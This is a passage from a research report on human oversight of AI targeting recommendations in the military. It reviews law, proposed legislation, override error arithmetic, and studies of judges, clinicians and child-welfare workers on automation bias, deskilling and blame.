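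Careless reliance on a recommendation can breach the law of war without exposing anyone to criminal prosecution. Under the Rome Statute, which the United States has not joined, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. Orenstein concludes that a mistake caused by old database entries falls well short of that standard if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school.

### Why target vetting can be optional

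Commanders must verify a target, but vetting is only one way to do it. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* names the CIA and the National Security Agency among the bodies involved. Under the 2016 manual, a target's electronic folder must cover possible harm to civilians and the intelligence the United States would gain or lose by striking before it is ready for vetting.

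US commanders must follow joint doctrine except when they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise, so doctrine leaves more discretion than a statute would. Flexibility is also needed for practical reasons, since an hour-long review is useless if a launcher can fire and drive away within ten minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) defines a timeframe for "expedited" vetting, which allows a faster review where skipping review would be risky.

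Neither reason explains much about Minab, where the target was a building and planners had been reviewing targets before the war. Skipping the formal review also doesn't remove the obligation to check. According to Orenstein, US doctrine requires current data and a review of all available intelligence, and targeting officers shouldn't accept a database label without checking it. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) notes a warning in the manual, printed in bold, that a lack of due diligence can have strategic consequences.

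Several parties share responsibility for this check. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies the data, targeting officers and military lawyers review the target, and a commander approves it. They have several chances to notice an error, but only if someone brings new evidence. A lawyer who relies on the same old database entry will miss the error.

### Rules that name automation bias

The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* urges states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It covers military AI generally, so it applies to decision support systems as well as weapons. But it is voluntary, and training does not give analysts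 access to evidence or the power to stop anything.

Governments have also been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Under a May 2025 draft quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states would take measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible. That would require more than training, since a state can't correct the bias without first measuring it. The draft concerns weapons that select and attack targets, so a state could reasonably argue that it does not cover software that only advises a commander. Delegates were still meeting on 1 September 2026, when a Human Rights Watch representative addressed them (Human Rights Watch 2026), so the wording may have changed since May 2025.

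The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the clearest power to override. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match made by certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it.

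The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates it. A classifier that a border police force also uses could fall under the Act for that use. An officer checking a face at a border might therefore have a firmer legal power to reject the software's answer than an analyst checking a target. The civilian duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

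### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to write a requirement for human judgement into law so that a defence secretary could not remove it. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the draft would require autonomous weapons and related AI to allow human supervision and intervention. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses.

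Those records would fill some of the gaps that now stop auditors from finding repeated errors. But the draft doesn't require anyone to look at the records before a strike. It would also give a large role to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, which published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards. The bill was still before Congress in early December.

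A separate House bill from July comes closest to requiring a check of each case. For its first five years as law, it would require commanders to verify every AI-generated target with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt.

At Minab, the school could still have passed this check as a target, because the faulty target database was itself a non-AI source. The bill, as Axios describes it, does not require a source independent of the recommendation, such as a recent photograph. The exemption is understandable because an incoming missile leaves little time for a check, but it also covers the kind of system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

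ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that a person should have at least five seconds to decide, with waivers and exclusions for urgent defence. This would prevent a purely reflexive click, but the 20 seconds that Israeli personnel reportedly spent on each Lavender name would easily meet the requirement. In its statement on a letter to Congress, ARI asks for something more useful, "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". In the case of the drilling rig, that would mean time to find the earlier footage.

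### Approval and control

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

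*Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, explains how people may keep the formal authority to decide while a faster pace leaves them less time to think and the software's ranking and framing narrow the options they consider. A commander whose screen shows only a choice of weapons for striking a lorry is in that position.

Defenders of current practice reply that the important distinction is between software that advises and software that decides. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". On this view, the chain of command already makes clear who is responsible, and more rules would mainly slow down the people accountable for the result.

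A rule that required the same check for every target would not account for the value of speed. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that new tools had cut the work of synchronising targeting from weeks to hours. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, people there could die because of the delay from an extra review.

But knowing who is responsible after a strike doesn't help anyone notice an error before it. The commander who approved the school at Minab was responsible under any reading of the rules, and the strike still went ahead. The argument from speed is also much weaker for buildings than for launchers, because a building will still be there after an analyst has looked at a recent picture. Rules could require a fresh, independent check of fixed targets and allow commanders to shorten it for moving ones.

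## When people override a recommendation, do they improve the result?

Rules can allow people to reject recommendations, but this improves results only if the recommendations they reject are mostly wrong.

### Errors removed and errors added

Consider a choice with two answers, such as "launcher" or "not a launcher". The software is right with probability *p*. The analyst overrides its wrong advice at a rate *d* and its right advice at a rate *f*. With only two answers, overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer, and overriding right advice always gives the wrong one. Her final answer is therefore wrong if she accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice:

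joint error rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *pf*

Without the analyst, the error rate would be 1 − *p*. She lowers it only if the share of cases in which she corrects an error, (1 − *p*)*d*, is greater than the share in which she introduces one, *pf*.

| Software is right (*p*) | She overrides wrong advice (*d*) | She overrides right advice (*f*) | Errors, software alone | Errors, with the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
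| 90% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 1% | 5.45% |
| 90% | 80% | 5% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 5% | 1% | 5.15% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.7% |

The analyst is equally skilled in the first two rows. Over 1,000 cases with the weaker software, she corrects 50 of its 100 errors and adds 45 of her own. With the better software, she corrects 5 of its 10 errors and adds about 50. If she still caught half of the better software's errors, she would have to reject fewer than about one in 200 correct recommendations to reduce the total number of errors.

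The number of overrides is not enough to tell whether they improve the result. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), software is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. If they override only the incorrect recommendations, they are always right, but if they override only correct ones, they are right a third of the time.

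In the formula, *p* is the share of the recommendations the analyst sees that are right. For the flags of the "95% accurate" detector described earlier, *p* was only 16%. An analyst who reviewed only those flags, with *d* at 50% and *f* at 5%, would cut the share of wrong decisions from 84% to about 43%. The argument that good software makes overrides harmful therefore doesn't apply to such a detector.

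### What access and unequal costs change

Telling analysts to be more sceptical will probably make them override more right advice (*f*) as well as more wrong advice (*d*). If the analyst in the first row began overriding 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, the joint error rate would rise to 12%, which is worse than the software alone.

Access to good evidence can raise *d* without raising *f*. A clear picture from the side shows whether the lorry carries a drill or launch rails, so it gives the analyst no new reason to reject a correct label. The third row shows this improvement. When the software is right 99% of the time, catching 80% of its errors is not enough to improve the result. The picture must also stop the analyst from rejecting correct labels, as in the last row.

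Seeing the software's reasoning may not improve people's overrides. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants judging used-car prices saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only the combined advice. They also rejected less of the right advice. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its assessments agreed, so participants were treating agreement as a sign of accuracy when it wasn't. An analyst using a tool that combines sources could make the same mistake when two sources agree.

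The formula also counts all errors equally. If striking a drilling rig is much worse than missing a launcher, an analyst may be worth having even if she increases the number of errors. In the second row of the table, she is worth having if accepting a wrong "launcher" label does at least about ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These harms are hard to compare because a missed launcher can also kill people. The comparison is easier if the analyst can ask for another look, since wrongly doubting a label may then take only a few more minutes of flying time.

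### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people catch wrong advice in real work. The county's child-welfare hotline uses an algorithm that scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and staff decide which families to investigate. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the fault fed it some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the algorithm should have produced.

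Staff were good at spotting cases that the software had scored too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The outcomes supported these decisions, since more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated.

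Staff were less good at rejecting false alarms. The software marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. They investigated 66% of all the cases marked mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have been. The difference is modest, though a family with a lower score might still have needed a visit. This is the more worrying finding for military staff, because the label on the drilling rig is also a false alarm.

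De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for the workers' success. The workers could hear what the caller had reported and open the original records, which the glitch had not changed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study can't separate the effects of access and experience, and it doesn't show that anyone noticed the glitch. The workers may just have formed their own view from better information. The study also judged their decisions against the score the algorithm should have given, which could itself have been wrong about a child.

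### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

Evidence from bail decisions is much less favourable to human judgement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large US city. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

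Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group. The researchers extrapolated from those judges to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled just for releasing more people.

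About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure is less certain. The 90% and 69% figures are shares of judges, not of overrides.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had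 been arrested for serious violence while on release. An analyst might react similarly in the week after her unit missed a launcher.

Years of experience did not predict which judges did better. Former police work was the only background factor that did, and judges who had been police officers were less likely to be in the better group. A military that wanted to give its best analysts more freedom to override recommendations would need to measure how good their decisions are, because rank or length of service might be a poor guide.

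The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people resist a malfunctioning tool, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether people improve on a working one. The same hotline staff could catch faulty scores and still do worse than the algorithm when it worked. The bail judges also had little chance to learn about a case, since they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

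By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) found that a judge made more accurate decisions on cash bail than a risk score or a language model would have made alone. It analysed a randomised trial in which the judge received algorithmic recommendations in some cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Whether a judge does better than an algorithm evidently depends on the judge, the algorithm and the measure of success. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that algorithmic tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

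### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as effect sizes, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

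The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%.

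Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. This fits the formula, since people who can recognise a bird have a high *d* and a low *f*. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which advice to reject.

### Stronger models

As software improves, *p* rises and people must make fewer mistaken overrides to improve the result. The newest pooled evidence gives no sign that they are doing so. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most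 experiments didn't test the AI alone. It is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier review, but the margins of error overlap, so the gap may not have grown.

The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the experiments probably used weaker models than those available in late 2026. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work by hand.

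*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for the override formula from a reanalysis of more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

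Despite the second figure, people rejected right advice more often than wrong advice, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. In every 100 decisions, they rejected wrong advice about 10 times and right advice about 14 times. This rough calculation assumes that people who agreed with the AI from the start kept their answer. The ratio was worse in the used-car experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time. In every 100 decisions, participants removed about 10 errors and added about 21.

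The new analysis by Berger and colleagues shows that the pattern is widespread, but it uses studies published between 2019 and 2024, so it doesn't show how people handle the latest models.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people can go wrong by treating the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, when both draw on the same evidence. A similar problem occurred at Minab, where the recommendation and the target database contained the same mistake. In the model, once the AI is strong enough, it does better alone than with a person. This result concerns accuracy and gives little guidance on who should be allowed to order a strike.

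### Green's case against relying on human oversight

These results raise doubts about policies that treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore make faulty systems seem acceptable without fixing them, and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

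Green's example of misplaced reassurance is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult it at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the tool is useful only if it changes some decisions, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

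Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, even if a reviewer rejected 95% of the wrong matches and accepted 95% of the right ones, more than half of the matches the reviewer accepted would still be wrong. This is the strongest support for Green's view that reviewers can't make up for a bad enough tool.

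He doesn't propose removing the reviewers. He wants agencies to justify in writing why a system is suitable for a decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. They would also need public approval before using the system. For a secret targeting system, cleared officials outside the unit that wants it would have to stand in for the public, at least in part.

Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself, which may be an overstatement. The claim is plausible for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. But a person with a sharp side view of a lorry can check the algorithm's label in seconds, even if she could never have searched a thousand hours of video to find the lorry.

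### Three replies to Green

#### Rare but catastrophic errors

Average error rates give every mistake equal weight, though some matter far more than others. A reviewer who wrongly rejects dozens of minor recommendations but stops a strike on a school has done far more good than harm. Reviewers can also help when the software breaks, as it did in Allegheny County, where staff investigated the highest-risk families about as often even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

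A reviewer kept as a safeguard against occasional software failures can still add more errors than she removes. Suppose software is right 99% of the time for 50 weeks of the year and 30% of the time for the two weeks after a bad update. Without a reviewer, its error rate for the year would be 3.7%. With a reviewer who catches half of the errors but rejects 5% of the right advice, the rate would be 6.6%. If she rejected only 1% of the right advice, it would be 2.8%. A system-level audit that found the bad update within a day might prevent more errors than either reviewer.

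Minab also suggests that people don't necessarily stop the catastrophic errors. The argument holds only if reviewers are good at catching those errors in particular, and nobody has measured how well they catch them in strikes.

#### Information that the software lacks

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence for this reply. In a randomised trial of 4,681 reported families, teams of child-protection workers could see an algorithm's score for some families but not others. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in families whose scores were available, although the workers investigated no more families overall. The score was based on the family's history, while the workers also knew what the caller had just reported. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score let them concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed in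 the family.

The trial shows that the tool helped the workers. The evidence that the workers also improved on the tool is weaker, because the algorithm alone did not make the decisions for any group of families. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have done by itself, and concluded that the workers with the tool probably did better.

People may also use information the algorithm lacks as an excuse to override it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of similar discussions. Workers ignored middling scores, and when they departed from a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past. That could be a good reason or one they came up with after deciding. Most of the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and it made their decisions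 worse.

#### Accountability

Berger and colleagues give as one reason to keep people involved that a court can hold a person, but not an algorithm, responsible for a decision. This would still be a good reason if the person added a few errors, because a family whose relatives died in a strike is owed an answer from somebody.

Accountability may not lead to better overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges had less to fear if the decision went wrong.

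Officers could respond to the same incentive. If a commander rejects the software's "launcher" label and a rocket later hits a base, there will be a record that the commander overruled a correct label. Approving the strike may be safer for the commander's career, even when the label is doubtful.

### How much of this applies to intelligence?

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between tasks with an answer that people could in principle find out and forecasts of what someone will do. Identifying the lorry is the first kind of task, so the bird pictures may be a better guide to it than the bail decisions. Assessing whether a government will attack next month is closer to bail, so the evidence gives less reason to expect an analyst's overrides to help. Military images still differ from the bird pictures in an important way, because an enemy may build decoys to fool the classifier.

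Researchers could score the civilian decisions because courts later recorded new arrests and hospitals recorded injuries. A military analyst's unit may never learn whether she was right. If she dismisses a "launcher" label, the lorry may drive away without being identified, and if she confirms the label, the strike may destroy the evidence. Her unit would then know how often she overrode the software but neither *d* nor *f*. The West Point experiment can't supply them because of how it counted rejections.

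The bail researchers faced a milder version of this problem, and even they needed thousands of similar cases, near-random assignment and one clear measure of success. An intelligence agency could meet some of these conditions for routine image work. It could assign flags to analysts at random and send a sample of both confirmed and dismissed flags to a second team with better evidence. But the agency would have no similar cases to compare with a one-off judgement about a foreign leader's intentions. Even if events later matched the analyst's view, one outcome couldn't show whether she had been right to override the software or just lucky.

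## What happens to professional judgement over time?

How often an analyst corrects the software's errors, and how often she introduces errors of her own, can change over her career, and using the software may be one reason. She may get worse at a task she no longer does herself, or come to reason like everyone else who uses the same tool. She may also learn that she will take the blame for its mistakes. Each effect needs its own evidence, since an analyst could keep all her skill and still stop objecting for fear of blame.

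### Losing a skill by handing it over

In 1983 the psychologist Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises it, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, which leaves the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. An analyst who has spent five years confirming yellow boxes may no longer be good at telling a folded mast from launch rails, the skill she needs to catch the classifier's mistake.

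The most discussed evidence comes from medicine, so it is only an analogy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

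The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested they may just have changed their habits.

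Critics also object that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per procedure did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the fall in the main measure, although it could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not change, but there were fewer than 50 of them in each period.

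The detection rate on days when the software was on is more troubling. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier. This difference too could be due to chance, but it may be a sign that the patients or the workload had changed.

The best follow-up so far is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

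| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill, and no lasting gain after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the trial was too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. AI also did not help those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

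Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline among the Polish doctors may therefore have been real but temporary, which would suggest a lapse of attention more than a lost skill. Even a temporary decline would matter to a military unit that normally has a classifier but loses it whenever an enemy jams the network.

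A longer study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the research team included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than using it.

Outside medicine, most of the recent experiments tested people who were not experts. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice software engineers by Shen and Tamkin, in which those with AI assistance were worse at understanding and debugging code. They had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading tasks. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, those whose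 assistant was taken away performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had one. They had probably become less willing to make an effort, since 15 minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested a task closer to intelligence work. For a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with an AI system. By the fourth week, their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. But as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, no comparison group did the same work without AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the fall.

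Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned with the software did better colonoscopies afterwards, though it compared only six doctors.

The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured how well doctors find growths without AI. An analyst reviewing a classifier has a different task, which is to notice when its label is wrong. She could get slower at searching raw video and still be good at spotting a mislabelled lorry.

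van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the software is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for stronger trials.

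### Do analysts start to think alike?

Agreement among several analysts is reassuring only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose three analysts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They will all be wrong in fewer than one case in 100 (0.2³ = 0.8%). If they all copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, they will all be wrong in one case in five, but a reader of their reports will still see three analysts in agreement.

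Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that widespread use of the same models could make people write and reason alike. Language models learn to predict likely text, so they tend to favour common phrasings and ideas over rare ones. People who use the models pick up these phrasings and ideas, and some of what they write becomes training data for later models.

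The paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026 and attracted attention in the defence press. Grimmett calls it an opinion paper in the announcement for the University of Southern California, where the researchers work. It reviews other people's studies, mostly of essays, social media posts and brainstorming, and contains no new data. In one study, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people working unaided, but their ideas were less varied. In another, a writing assistant designed to favour one view shifted what participants wrote and their later survey answers. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack studies of long-term effects.

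Dehghani applied the argument to intelligence, telling Defense One that the step-by-step reasoning of these models can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them identify rare exceptions. This is plausible, but he is predicting how analysts will behave from research on other people. Intuition is also not always worth protecting, as the bail judges showed when they overrode an algorithm that was better than they were.

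People may also agree more because more of them are right. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians read X-rays with and without AI. Their agreement rose from 0.49 without AI to 0.61 with it, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three less experienced clinicians also became more accurate. An agency that found its analysts agreeing more often would need to check whether they were also right more often.

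Convergence would be most harmful if people lost the knowledge that only they have. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, which found that people working with AI can lose their "unique knowledge", meaning what they know that the AI does not. This knowledge is a large part of the reason for keeping a human reviewer. Channels for dissent also depend on it, because an agency can record an alternative view only if somebody still holds one.

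### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over the system. Elish calls this operator a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and of those who built and managed it.

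One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The automatic safety system started extra pumps, but the operators shut them off because they believed there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Yet early news coverage focused on "human error".

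Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. In this report's terms, they overrode a correct automatic action because their displays misled them. But blaming only the operators leaves out the people who designed the control room and those who ignored the pipe.

The same thing may have happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the car's software had also failed to identify the victim.

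A few famous accidents can't show how often operators take unfair blame, and experiments on blame have had conflicting results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when their teammate was an AI than when it was another human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

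Some operators also deserve blame. The analyst who reported nuclear components on a Chinese ship apparently had access to the intelligence that disproved the claim. But the officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab could not see the 2019 note about the site. An inquiry that blamed only them would hold them responsible for a failure of the system and leave the databases unconnected.

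Fear of blame could push an analyst in either direction. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *q* that a "launcher" label is wrong. She expects blame *F* if she follows a wrong label, and blame *O* if she overrides a right one. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will override when:

*q* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

If an analyst expects nine times as much blame for overriding a right label as for following a wrong one, she will override only when she is more than 90% sure the label is wrong. Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by the Science Media Centre, made a similar point about doctors, who may find it less risky to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it. But in the month after a scandal over a mistaken strike, the analyst may expect the opposite ratio of blame. She would then reject any label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and dismiss many real launchers.

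Both responses are inferences from Elish's argument, not measured results. The closest evidence is that bail judges became more lenient when an algorithm shielded them from blame, and it supports only the first response. Either threshold would be sensible if blame matched the harm done, but blame also depends on which mistakes become public.

Software can also restrict what a person can decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues warn in *Don't blame me* (2026) that a system that wrongly narrows an overseer's options may undermine the moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. A commander whose screen offers only a choice of aircraft might feel less responsible for judging whether the lorry is a launcher, while everyone else still holds the commander fully responsible.

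### Never hearing whether an objection was right

People usually get better at making judgements by finding out when they were wrong. Restricted access to audits and records may therefore do lasting harm, because analysts can't learn from their objections if they never find out which were correct. This is a hypothesis. For the nearest support, *Ontological deskilling* summarises an argument from the medical literature that doctors who delegate tasks to software lose chances for "repetition, correction, and consolidation".

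In Shaw and Nave's experiment on cognitive surrender, people rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they received both feedback and payment, but the experiment did not test whether the improvement lasted.

Partial feedback could be worse than none. Suppose an analyst dismisses 40 "launcher" labels in a year, and 30 of the vehicles are harmless lorries while ten really are launchers. Four of those launchers later fire on friendly troops, and her unit traces the errors back to her. Nobody follows up the 30 lorries. Because she has heard about four failures and no successes, she may conclude that she should stop objecting, even though three-quarters of her objections were correct.

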